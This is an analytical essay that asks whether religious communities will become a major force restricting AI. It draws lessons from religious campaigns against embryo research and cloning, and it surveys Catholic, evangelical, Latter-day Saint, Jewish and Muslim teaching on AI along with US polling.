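# Will religious communities become a major force restricting AI?

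## How religious groups restricted embryo research and cloning

Several religious communities now publish teaching on artificial intelligence (AI) and lobby legislators about it. Earlier campaigns against embryo research and human cloning are a fairly close precedent for judging whether these communities will become a major force restricting AI. From the mid-1990s to 2009, Catholic and evangelical Christian groups helped limit United States public funding for research on embryonic stem cells. These cells can grow into any tissue of the body, but taking them from an early human embryo destroys it. The same groups pressed Congress to ban human cloning, and governments that also wanted a ban raised the issue at the United Nations.

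Journalists quote religious leaders on nearly everything, so being quoted does not make a religious body a major force. A body is decisive if the rule would have been different without it, and a partner if it strengthens a coalition whose other members have their own reasons. It is merely audible if politicians and reporters quote it but nothing changes. A decisive body is a major force, but a partner is one only if the coalition would have struggled to win without it. No one can observe what would have happened without the churches, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as who voted how, what secular experts had already recommended, and what happened in countries with different alliances.

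### Why destroying an embryo was wrong in itself

According to Banchoff's *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States* (2008), the Catholic Church at first objected to in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), the creation of embryos in a laboratory, mainly as an artificial intrusion into procreation. The American bishops turned to the embryo itself and opposed all research on it only in the mid-1980s, once IVF had become a popular treatment for infertility. In 1987 the Vatican issued *Donum Vitae*, an instruction on reproductive technology. According to Campbell's *Resistance and Meaning* (1998), it rejected cloning because cloning would produce a human being with no connection to sexual union.

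This was a categorical ban, a rule that forbids an act whatever its benefits. Richard Doerflinger, an official of the US bishops' conference, explained the reasoning to a presidential bioethics council, some of whose members had talked of balancing medical benefits against ethical limits. In *Public Policy Regarding Human Embryo Research*, Doerflinger (2003) argued that the two cannot be weighed against each other. He said the duty to help patients has no upper limit and people can pursue it in many ways and at many times, while the only way to meet the duty not to kill an innocent human being is to refrain. On this reasoning, better forecasts of cures cannot justify destroying an embryo, just as saving several people cannot justify killing one.

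All of this depends on the premise that an embryo is a human being whom nobody may kill. For listeners who doubted that, Doerflinger had a weaker argument. Between 1979 and 2002, four national advisory bodies had described the embryo as developing human life or as owed respect, and had then approved research that destroyed it. Doerflinger asked, in effect, what that respect amounted to.

*Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that legalised abortion, drew evangelicals into politics, and Campbell notes that evangelical writers treated cloning as part of the fight against abortion because the research would kill embryos. When a Massachusetts company announced in November 2001 that it had cloned human embryos, Richard Land, who led the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy commission, called experiments that destroy embryos "unconscionable", according to Christianity Today's *Biotech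 Backlash*.

Jewish and Muslim authorities mostly did not accept that an embryo is a person from conception. At a Washington discussion summarised in Pew Research Center's *Religious Perspectives Differ On Research and Human Cloning*, Rabbi Moses Tendler of Yeshiva University said that Jewish tradition dates personhood from 40 days after conception, and Abdulaziz Sachedina, a scholar of religion, attributed the same view to Sunni Muslims. Researchers take stem cells well before that point, from embryos about five days old. Tendler also spoke of a positive obligation to cure disease, which made the research close to a duty. Neither speaker welcomed cloning to produce children, though some Jewish thinkers whom Campbell surveys would have allowed it as a last resort for infertile couples. Religious bodies thus held different positions on the embryo, and in the United States the ones with the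 strictest view were also large and politically organised.

### Federal money and cloning bills in the United States

Secular experts had recommended federal support for some embryo research since 1979, when a government ethics board approved it in principle. Federal rules required such a board to review each project, but the government let the board lapse in 1980, so it could not fund any of this research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. In 1994, a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, proposed paying for studies of embryos left over from IVF and, within limits, for creating embryos to study. The Catholic bishops and the anti-abortion movement attacked the proposal. President Clinton rejected the part about creating embryos, and Republicans won control of Congress that November.

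The result was the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a clause attached to a spending bill that became law on 26 January 1996. It bars the health department from funding research that destroys embryos or the creation of embryos for research. According to the 2013 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, Congress renewed the amendment in every annual health budget that followed.

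In November 1998 two university teams, using money from the Geron Corporation, announced that they had isolated human embryonic stem cells. Because an extracted cell is not an embryo, the health department's chief lawyer concluded in January 1999 that the rider allowed the government to fund work on such cells as long as somebody else had paid for the extraction. Clinton's officials wrote guidelines on that basis, but George W. Bush took office before the NIH had approved any grants. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise under which federal money could fund research only on stem-cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed on that date. The official registry listed 78 of them, but only 21 turned out to be usable.

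Bush's rule barred federal support for every newer stem-cell line, so strictly that laboratories built duplicate facilities to keep federally funded equipment away from the newer cells, according to the Congressional Research Service. Research continued, however. NIH spending on human embryonic stem cells under the rule rose from $24 million in 2004 to $88 million in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2009), and private research remained legal under federal law. In November 2004, California's voters approved Proposition 71, which, as *Stepping Into and Out of the Void* recounts, raised $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research. Over the planned ten years, that is about $300 million a year, more than three times the NIH's 2008 figure, though the state money could also go to other kinds of stem cell. Scientists never agreed on whether the country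 fell behind its competitors, according to *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*.

The campaign against cloning sought more than the campaign against embryo research but achieved less. Cloning here means making an embryo from the nucleus of a body cell, either to produce a birth (reproductive cloning) or to obtain cells for study and treatment (research cloning). A bill from Representative Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, would have made both a crime. The House passed it by 265 to 162 on 31 July 2001. The legislative summary *Cloning* records that the House passed it again by 241 to 155 on 27 February 2003. Two months before the second vote, Clonaid, a company tied to the Raelian religious movement, which favours cloning, announced the birth of a cloned baby but offered no proof.

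The Senate never voted on Weldon's ban. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* traces the deadlock to rival bills, mostly from Democrats, that would have outlawed placing a cloned embryo in a womb while leaving research cloning legal. Opponents called these "clone-and-kill" bills because scientists could only freeze or destroy the embryos they made. According to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning*, every member who spoke in the 2001 debate opposed cloned babies, yet Congress passed no law against them. A ban on reproductive cloning alone reached the House floor in 2007 but lost by 204 to 213. Legislators who think that destroying an embryo is killing cannot comfortably vote for a bill that allows it, even when the bill would give them half of what they want by banning the birth of cloned babies.

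Congress twice passed bills to fund research on stem cell lines from leftover IVF embryos, regardless of when the lines were created, and President Bush vetoed both. The first passed the House in May 2005 by 238 to 194 and the Senate in July 2006 by 63 to 37. Bush vetoed it on 19 July 2006, his first veto as president, saying that it "crosses a moral boundary", as reported by the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. The House tried to override the veto the same day, but the vote of 235 to 193 fell 51 short of the required two-thirds, according to Baptist Press. The second, nearly identical bill passed in 2007 by 63 to 34 in the Senate and 247 to 176 in the House, and Bush vetoed it on 20 June.

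By then the restriction depended on the president alone, and Barack Obama removed it by executive order on 9 March 2009. The older and narrower Dickey-Wicker rider stayed in force, and opponents of the research sued, arguing that it also covered work on cells already extracted from embryos. They won a halt of about two and a half weeks in 2010 but then lost on appeal. By January 2013 the Congressional Research Service counted 200 stem cell lines eligible for federal money.

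### The United Nations and Italy

The demand for a ban on all human cloning met the same opposition at the United Nations. In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning only. The United States and more than 60 allies wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too, according to Baptist Press. Countries that allowed research cloning refused, and the effort collapsed in November 2004.

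The UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration. Its legal committee approved the text on 18 February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005). Fewer than half of the 191 members at the time voted for it. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they offend human dignity and the protection of life, which governments can read as either "because" or "to the extent that". The British ambassador called the text ambiguous, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

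All the Islamic states abstained in the committee, reportedly because they had no agreed theological view on whether stem-cell research destroys human life (*UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents*, Times Higher Education, 2005).

Of these cases, Italy is where a church gained the most. In February 2004 its parliament passed Law 40, which banned research on embryos, freezing embryos and using donated eggs or sperm. The historian of medicine Gilberto Corbellini, a critic of the law, writes in *Reproductive medicine, politics and religion in Italy*, published in Ogmius Newsletter, that politicians who looked to the Church for guidance drafted the law with right-wing liberals who wanted the Church as an ally. Opponents forced a referendum on its main prohibitions, scheduled for June 2005.

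An Italian referendum counts only if more than half the electorate votes, so the bishops, with the support of Pope Benedict XVI, urged Italians to stay at home. This was more effective than asking Catholics to vote "no", because "no" votes would have counted toward the threshold, while Catholics who stayed home added to the number of people who would not have voted anyway. Only about 26% of the electorate voted, so the law stood, even though at least three-quarters of those who voted wanted to loosen it.

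Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *With Too Few Voting, Effort to Ease Italian Fertility Law Fails* disagreed about how much the Church was responsible for the low turnout. Some pointed out that Italian referendums rarely succeed and that this one fell on a sunny June weekend. Pozzoli, writing for openDemocracy, cites surveys suggesting that the bishops' abstention campaign influenced more than a third of the electorate. Turnout fell about 24 points short of the level needed for a valid result. If the surveys are right and most of those people would otherwise have voted, the campaign kept the referendum from being valid, though nobody can say which way a fuller turnout would have gone. Corbellini also blames a divided scientific community and business leaders who, unlike those in California, showed no interest. Couples got around the law by going abroad for treatment, and in April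 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down its ban on donated eggs and sperm, as *Italian law on medically assisted reproduction* recounts.

### How much of this was religion?

Most people disliked the idea of cloned babies whatever their faith, and experts who advised against cloning them often cited only safety. After scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, Clinton asked a federal bioethics commission for advice. The commission heard religious testimony at length, but Campbell reports that it based its recommendation of a ban solely on the risk of harm to the child. Only one of 277 attempts in the sheep experiment had produced a live animal. A National Academies panel also wanted reproductive cloning banned, with a review within five years if new safety data justified one, but wanted research cloning allowed, according to the Congressional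 Research Service (2003). The Food and Drug Administration had already claimed authority in 1998 to refuse permission for cloning a child, again on safety grounds.

Safety concerns and unease therefore explain the opposition to reproductive cloning quite well, even without religious influence, but they poorly explain the opposition to embryo research and research cloning. Experiments on leftover IVF embryos put nobody's safety at risk, and the expert bodies that worried about cloned children accepted embryo research. Public opposition to research cloning was also weaker. In *Cloning*, Javitt, Suthers and Hudson (2005) drew on a survey of 4,834 Americans and found a large majority against cloning for reproduction and a smaller majority against making embryos for research. People did not hold these views firmly, and their views probably followed their positions on abortion.

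The churches had partners on the left in opposing cloning, and these allies mattered more than the usual accounts of the religious right suggest. Judy Norsigian, a feminist health writer who supported abortion rights, testified against cloning, and Brent Blackwelder of the environmental group Friends of the Earth was a prominent opponent. Some women's health advocates feared a trade in human eggs. In the 2001 House vote, 63 Democrats supported Weldon's bill. If they had all voted against it, it would have failed by 202 to 225.

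Germany's Embryo Protection Law of 1991 made research that destroys embryos a crime in private as well as public laboratories, with prison terms of up to three years. Banchoff points out that Germans practise religion far less than Americans do. But the Catholic and Protestant churches issued a joint declaration, and majorities of Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens agreed with them. This agreement drew on the memory of Nazi eugenics and on a constitution that opens with human dignity. Although the German churches were weaker than the American ones, they got a stricter law because they were not fighting the secular left.

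The case that religious groups were decisive is strongest for American federal funding. Expert panels had recommended federal support, and majorities in both chambers voted to widen it in 2006 and 2007, but the restriction survived because a president who openly shared the churches' premise vetoed the bills. Without Catholic and evangelical opposition, it is hard to see who would have written the 1996 rider or defended the 2001 limit.

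Even there, the coalition was starting to split. As hopes of treating Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease grew, public opinion shifted towards embryo research, and Banchoff describes how prominent religious conservatives came to support it too. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah decided after long prayer that "being pro-life means helping the living". Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, broke with Bush on the issue in 2005, while still affirming that life begins at conception.

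In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto reprogrammed mouse skin cells to behave like embryonic stem cells, and in November 2007 two groups did the same with human cells. Both vetoes came before the human result, so it cannot explain the restrictions, but it helps explain why the dispute eased. For the first time, the ban's supporters could say that patients might get comparable cells without anyone destroying an embryo. Many scientists still wanted to pursue both kinds of cell, and Banchoff, writing a few months later, doubted that laboratory advances would settle the political dispute.

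### Three conditions for success

A handful of past cases suggest three conditions under which religious groups restrict a technology. With so few cases, these conditions are better treated as a checklist than as a firm rule.

A sustained religious campaign requires a teaching that categorically forbids the act. Catholic and evangelical leaders believed that destroying embryos was wrong in itself, so they kept opposing it for decades even as the promised benefits grew. Where a tradition permitted it for a good enough reason, as most Jewish and Muslim authorities did, its members had no cause to organise against it. Categorical teaching also made compromise on cloning very hard, so it can sustain a campaign but doesn't guarantee a law.

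Religious groups also needed organised voters and allies in office to turn their beliefs into restrictions. The anti-abortion movement had its own lobbyists and legislators before anyone had isolated a human stem cell, so it could add opposition to embryo research to its programme with little extra effort. Religious groups' allies included an American president who could veto bills and, in Germany, secular parties that had their own reasons for supporting restrictions. A new American president lifted the limit on research funding within weeks of taking office in 2009.

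Finally, the measure has to be one that the state can adopt without giving up much. Declining to fund research costs a treasury nothing, and it provoked less resistance than a prohibition would have because companies and states could carry on with their own money. The UN declaration was also easy to adopt because it wasn't binding. Weldon's cloning ban would have put scientists in prison and closed off a line of medical research, and the Senate twice failed to pass it. Germany did impose a ban despite such drawbacks, but only with the support of nearly every major party.

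## What religious teaching forbids and permits in AI

No major religious body has taught that building AI is always wrong. Those that have issued formal teaching mostly welcome the technology as a product of God-given talent and attach conditions to its use. They categorically ban only a few acts, chiefly letting a machine decide to kill someone and passing a machine off as a person. By contrast, Catholics and evangelicals opposed embryo research for decades because they believed that destroying an embryo is always wrong.

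### Catholic teaching

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025) gives the fullest religious account of what AI is. Two Vatican departments, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, wrote the note mainly for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. Pope Francis approved it two weeks before its publication on 28 January 2025. According to the commentary *AI and the Vatican*, its purpose was not to correct errors or review practices contrary to the faith, as the doctrinal department has often done in such notes.

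The argument depends on the meaning of "intelligence". AI researchers usually define it by function, so a system is intelligent if it produces the right outputs. For example, a machine passes the Turing test if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican departments use the word for a faculty of the whole person. Following Thomas Aquinas, they distinguish reason, which works towards a conclusion step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly, and they hold that human intelligence needs both.

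The departments then describe human intelligence as embodied, relational and open to truth. In their account, body and soul form a single nature, so people come to understand things through their senses, through growing up and even through illness. People also learn with and through others, because God made them for communion. And they want to know why things are as they are, a search that goes beyond what can be measured and ends in God. AI systems have no body or personal history and work by computing over data, so the departments conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

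Anyone who believes that a mind is simply what a brain does will reject the premises about the soul. Some of the supporting claims could also become outdated, such as the remark that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. But the main argument doesn't depend on what machines can do now. According to a footnote, even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would still be functional in nature. No improvement in performance could therefore refute the argument, which also means it sets no level of capability at which developers ought to stop.

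It teaches that only humans can be moral agents, so they must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and regulation should hold companies and other legal entities accountable for the consequences. It also teaches that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud somebody is a grave wrong, as is using AI to deceive people in education or in sexual and other relationships. Surveillance meant to exploit people or restrict their freedom is, in its view, unjustifiable.

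These last rules are categorical, but fraud and exploitation were wrong before computers existed, and a company can obey all of the rules without changing the model it trains. For everything else, the departments ask people to judge each application in context, by whether it promotes human dignity and the common good. They describe technological progress as part of God's plan for creation.

Francis died in April 2025, and his successor, Leo XIV, made AI a theme of his papacy within days. He told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical (a letter of formal papal teaching), *Rerum novarum*, addressed the treatment of workers during the industrial revolution. He said AI now posed comparable challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Leo XIV signed his own first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, for the 135th anniversary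 of *Rerum novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

Leo is more critical of the AI industry than the 2025 note was. He writes that AI is not morally neutral (paragraph 104), which means that Catholics should examine how developers design a system as well as how customers use it. He argues that slowing the adoption of AI can be an act of responsible care (106). He also argues that "alignment", the engineers' term for making an AI system act on intended values, is not enough if a handful of people decide which morality the system follows (107).

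Leo's most quoted demand is that AI must be "disarmed" (110). The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) explains this as breaking up monopoly control and keeping algorithms under ethical constraints, international oversight and human agency. Leo does not mean that people should reject the technology, and a government could do everything he asks here and still have a large AI industry.

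An encyclical has much greater authority than a note from Vatican departments, and the essay *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* treats this as the main advance on the 2025 text. The Church expects Catholics to accept such teaching, but it has no power over AI companies or non-Catholics. Conditional teaching also leaves Catholics considerable room to disagree about legislation. Two Catholic senators can both accept that AI should serve human dignity and still vote on opposite sides of a licensing bill. The Church's teaching on embryos gave Catholic senators far less room to disagree about a bill that funded the destruction of embryos.

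### Evangelical statements

American evangelicals published a statement on AI well before the Vatican note. On 11 April 2019, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington. The ERLC is the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. The statement commits only those who signed it. Christianity Today (2019) counted about 65 initial endorsers, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw.

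Each of its twelve articles pairs something the signers affirm with something they deny. For example, they denied that the use of AI is morally neutral, seven years before Leo made a similar point. The Baptist Standard's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence* quotes a passage in which they affirm using AI to inform moral decisions because it "often mimics or exceeds human ability" at processing data. But they deny that humans can or should hand over their moral accountability.

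The articles on work, war and government, which the ERLC summarised when it released the statement, follow the same pattern. The signers hold that work is part of God's plan for human beings and that a person's worth does not depend on economic contribution. That defends the dignity of people who lose their jobs to machines, but it does not forbid the machines. AI in warfare, in their view, should follow love of neighbour and the principles of just war, the Christian tradition on when and how a state may fight. They hold that governments exist to protect human beings, and that neither governments nor companies should use AI to infringe God-given rights. They also affirm legitimate uses in policing, intelligence and surveillance. They come closest to an outright ban when they deny that the pursuit of sexual pleasure justifies developing or using AI.

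In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. It favors approaching AI from hope "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection", and asks civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use it with the utmost care. It ends by confessing that no technology can ever usurp the power of God, a belief that gives those who hold it one less reason to fear AI.

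Richard Land, the critic of embryo research who led the ERLC from 1988 to 2013, noted in The Christian Post (2023) that convention resolutions do not bind any Southern Baptist individual or institution, though he considered them a serious indicator of the denomination's consensus. By that measure, AI had become a lower priority by 2026. *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (Baptist Message, 2026) lists the eleven resolutions that messengers adopted in Orlando that June, and none was about AI as such. The closest one affirmed responsible use of digital tools in ministry but said they cannot replace a church that meets in person.

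Another of the eleven resolutions shows how Southern Baptists write when they want a categorical ban. It restated their opposition to euthanasia and assisted suicide "in all its forms", according to The Baptist Record's *America 250, immigration, assisted suicide among issues addressed in SBC resolutions* (2026). The draft in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) called on governments at every level to resist legalisation and dismissed safeguards as often temporary, citing Canada and the Netherlands. In the 2023 AI resolution, by contrast, the messengers asked leaders to put human dignity at the centre of any rules and users to be honest, but did not call on governments to prohibit anything.

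### Latter-day Saint, Jewish and Muslim rules

In March 2024 the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints issued principles for its leaders' and staff's use of AI. They cover spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability, and contain no demands of legislators. Church departments may use AI to support people's connection with God but not to replace it. In November 2024 David A. Bednar, one of the church's apostles, told young adults that AI is not inherently bad, but warned them about artificial companions that cannot care for them. Gerrit W. Gong, another apostle, has since urged developers to test how fairly and accurately their models portray religion.

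Jewish law has an old precedent for an artificial person. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, tells of a sage named Rava who created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. When Zeira spoke to the creature, it could not answer, so he returned it to dust. Later tradition called such a being a golem. Around 1700, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi considered whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He concluded that it could not, because Zeira would not have destroyed the creature if it could have served that purpose. He also reasoned that destroying it was not murder, since it had not formed inside a mother. The story contains no criticism of Rava for making the creature, so it offers little support for a ban on artificial minds.

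Daniel Nevins, a rabbi in the Conservative movement, which stands between Orthodox and Reform Judaism, wrote *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a responsum, or written ruling on religious law. He asked whether Jews are responsible for what machines do on their behalf, whether a robot could perform a religious duty, and what ethical rules should apply to autonomous machines in transport, medicine and war. He accepted the technology but held that the people who make and use it remain responsible for what it does. The movement's law committee approved the responsum, but individual Conservative rabbis decide whether to follow it in their congregations.

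The strictest rule from any of these communities comes from Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, Judaism. In 2023, rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New York State forbade their followers to use AI in any form, even over the telephone. The ban has real force within the community, and it extends the limits that many Haredi rabbis already place on the internet. But the rabbis meant it to protect their members from a bad influence, and they did not ask the state to stop anyone else from building or using AI.

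Islamic jurisprudence, or fiqh, generally presumes that worldly things are allowed unless a religious source forbids them. At its 2025 session in Doha, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of scholars attached to the 57-state Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, adopted a resolution permitting AI within the limits of Islamic law. Muslim authorities have been stricter about machines that take over the work of scholars. In 2023 scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, ruled that Muslims may not rely on an AI system's answers as religious guidance. Muslims who accept the issuing body's authority take such rulings seriously, but the rulings become state law only where a government adopts them.

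Muslim governments have so far been more interested in acquiring AI than in restraining it. In 2024, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization and Saudi Arabia's AI authority launched the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, which sets out voluntary ethical principles for developing AI.

### Destroying an embryo and training a model

Catholic teaching holds that taking stem cells from an embryo kills a human being, so stricter oversight could not make the procedure acceptable. Training a large language model involves no such killing. Engineers start with billions of random numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The Vatican departments mention the energy and water that AI consumes and the power it concentrates in a few companies. Other religious critics object to the use of writers' work without permission.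 But each complaint has a remedy that allows training to continue, such as cleaner electricity, competition law or payment to authors. A religious teacher who presses these complaints is therefore telling the company how to train its model, which is something the company can negotiate.

Training would look more like embryo research if people could wrong the model itself. Anyone who believed this might see deleting a model as a kind of killing. The churches that campaigned to protect embryos reject the idea that a model can be wronged. The Vatican departments hold that AI is a tool and cannot genuinely experience empathy, and the evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement denied that AI could ever equal the worth of beings made in God's image. Their high view of human beings leads them both to protect embryos and to deny that a model can be a victim.

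A better argument for a ban is that training a model that might help kill large numbers of people could wrong everyone it puts at risk. Most religious ethics would agree, but how wrong it is depends on how likely the harm is and what the developer has done to prevent it. Evidence that the model is safe would therefore weaken the objection. This differs from the Catholic objection to killing an embryo, which applies regardless of any evidence that doing so could lead to cures.

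### Killing, personhood and superintelligence

The clearest categorical ban is on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Francis called for a prohibition on their use and said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". The Vatican departments repeat his words and give two reasons. The first is that such weapons make war easier to start, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The second is that they lack the human capacity for moral judgment, which, on the departments' account of intelligence, no engineering can supply. That reason would hold even if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, so this ban, like the one on destroying embryos, does not depend on consequences.

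It also has support beyond Rome. The head of the World Council of Churches (2026), a fellowship of mostly Protestant and Orthodox churches, told an interfaith meeting that autonomous systems should never have ultimate authority over life and death. But the council cannot bind its member churches, and the Southern Baptist position is weaker. The 2019 signers deny that anyone can delegate moral culpability in war to AI, but a general could accept that and still deploy an autonomous weapon, taking the blame for what it does.

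Even the Catholic ban covers only a small part of military AI. An army may still use AI to find targets if a human decides whether to strike, and the Vatican departments ask only for the highest levels of ethical scrutiny of AI in armaments generally. The ban's effect therefore depends largely on what counts as a human decision. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds complies with the ban's wording but hardly fulfills its purpose.

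Legal personhood for AI would let a system own property, sign contracts or answer for harm in its own name. Catholic and evangelical teaching both point firmly against it. If only humans can bear moral responsibility, making the machine liable would let its owners escape theirs, and calling it a person would blur the distinction between humans and machines that Catholics and evangelicals want to keep. A lawyer could reply that companies are already legal persons and nobody mistakes them for human beings. Neither the Vatican note nor the Southern Baptist texts work through that reply, so opposition to AI personhood is more a strong inference from their teaching than settled doctrine. A ban on AI personhood would have little effect on developers, who can build and sell AI systems that aren't legal persons.

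A ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would restrict AI developers far more. The Vatican departments come closest to supporting one when they warn that people who turn to AI as a being greater than themselves risk making it a substitute for God. But this idolatry lies in how people regard the machine. If two laboratories trained identical models, one to cure diseases and the other to create a god, only the second would be guilty of it. The departments also say that the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival deserves serious attention, but they consider misuse by malicious people more pressing.

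Leo has put more weight on the danger without calling for a ban. On 28 September 2026, after President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a hoax, Leo told reporters that the concerns were not "fake news" and that political leaders and AI developers should meet to discuss them. He added that he was not in panic mode, as Nicole Winfield reported in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. Popes do not usually propose talks about things they consider wrong in themselves, so the proposal suggests that Leo does not see AI that way.

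Some religious figures have gone further as individuals. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. If those conditions were never met, the prohibition would restrict developers as much as an unconditional ban. But the statement leaves the question of safety to scientists, so a religious campaign based on it could lose its main argument once enough of them agreed that superintelligence could be built safely.

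## Religious voters, lobbying and AI law in the United States

In polls from the Bush years, support for embryo research was tens of percentage points lower among frequent churchgoers and white evangelicals than among people with no religion. Politicians who restricted the research were pleasing a distinct group of voters. AI has no such group of opponents, since most Americans distrust it and religious Americans distrust it about as much as everyone else.

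### What religious voters think of AI

Marquette Law School polled 964 adults across the country from 8 to 16 April 2026 and asked whether the development of AI was good or bad for society. Seventy percent said it was bad, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026).

| Group | Call AI "a bad thing" | People in group |
|---|---|---|
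| Born-again Protestants | 74% | 250 |
| No religion | 71% | 272 |
| Mainline Protestants | 70% | 177 |
| Catholics | 65% | 170 |
| Attend services weekly or more | 66% | 259 |
| Attend seldom or never | 73% | 500 |
| Republicans | 65% | 414 |
| Democrats | 73% | 400 |

Regular churchgoers were slightly less hostile to AI than people who rarely or never attend, though the seven-point gap is about as large as chance could plausibly produce in groups of this size. Marquette's tables break down answers by only one characteristic at a time, so they don't show whether the gap would remain among people of the same age, education and party. Churchgoers lean Republican, and Republicans are less negative about AI, but a rough calculation from how each group planned to vote suggests that party accounts for only one or two of the seven points. Age and education may account for more, since people over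 60 and people with postgraduate degrees were also less negative than average.

Born-again Protestants are the exception because they are not simply following their party on AI. They preferred Republican candidates for Congress by 63% to 25%, yet they were more negative about AI than Republicans as a whole. Catholics were the least negative of the large religious groups, but Marquette polled them a month before Pope Leo signed his encyclical.

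Marquette also asked whether the costs of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, outweigh the benefits. Half the sample heard a version that named Google and Meta, and the other half heard only "companies". Between the two versions, the share who said the costs were greater fell from 77% to 51% among Catholics but rose from 63% to 77% among mainline Protestants. There is no obvious reason why naming two companies would push these groups in opposite directions, and each figure rests on fewer than 100 people. When the two versions are pooled, people with no religion were the most likely to say the costs were greater, at about 78%, followed by mainline Protestants at 70%, born-again Protestants at 68% and Catholics at 63%.

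One survey did separate religion from other characteristics, but on a narrower subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that the more religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning AI systems that have experiences. The analysis controlled for age, gender, political leaning and use of AI, but not education. Among AI researchers, however, the more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems. A ban on conscious machines would do little to restrain a company that says its models are not conscious.

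Christian pollsters have mostly asked about AI in church life, and people can worry about that without wanting Congress to act. Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers in September 2025 and found that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity*. Religion Unplugged's *Young Urban Pastors More Likely To Use AI* reported that the figure was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. But the same churchgoers split almost evenly, 44% to 43%, on whether a pastor may use AI to help prepare a sermon. In late 2025, Barna Group found that most practising Christians and pastors worried about AI replacing God but used it anyway, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*.

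Larger surveys usually report views of AI by party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats Now Equally Concerned About AI in Daily Life*, based on 5,023 adults, found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025. By September 2026 the parties differed on a related question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in a poll of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly. White evangelicals and white Catholics favoured Republicans before the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Religious Groups Differ Widely in Their 2026 Midterm Preferences* (Smith, 2026). If AI becomes a party issue, the most politically organised conservative Christians will be in the party that is less worried about it.

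Those voters also have other priorities. PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026) has chapters on immigration, gender roles and election integrity but none on AI. About half of white evangelical Protestants rated immigration as one of their most critical issues. A dispute between the pope and the president would not obviously favour the pope. In May 2026, 47% of Republicans viewed Pope Leo favourably and 79% viewed Trump favourably, according to PRRI's *2026 American Identity Presentation Slides* (2026). Among white evangelicals, 67% viewed Trump favourably.

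### Letters to Trump and Congress

In May 2025 two evangelical ministers with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent him an open letter about AI. They favoured tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and suggested he convene an ethical council. They also said the United States must win the AI race, though not regardless of the consequences. That concession weakened their case, because Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was already warning that regulation would threaten America's lead over China.

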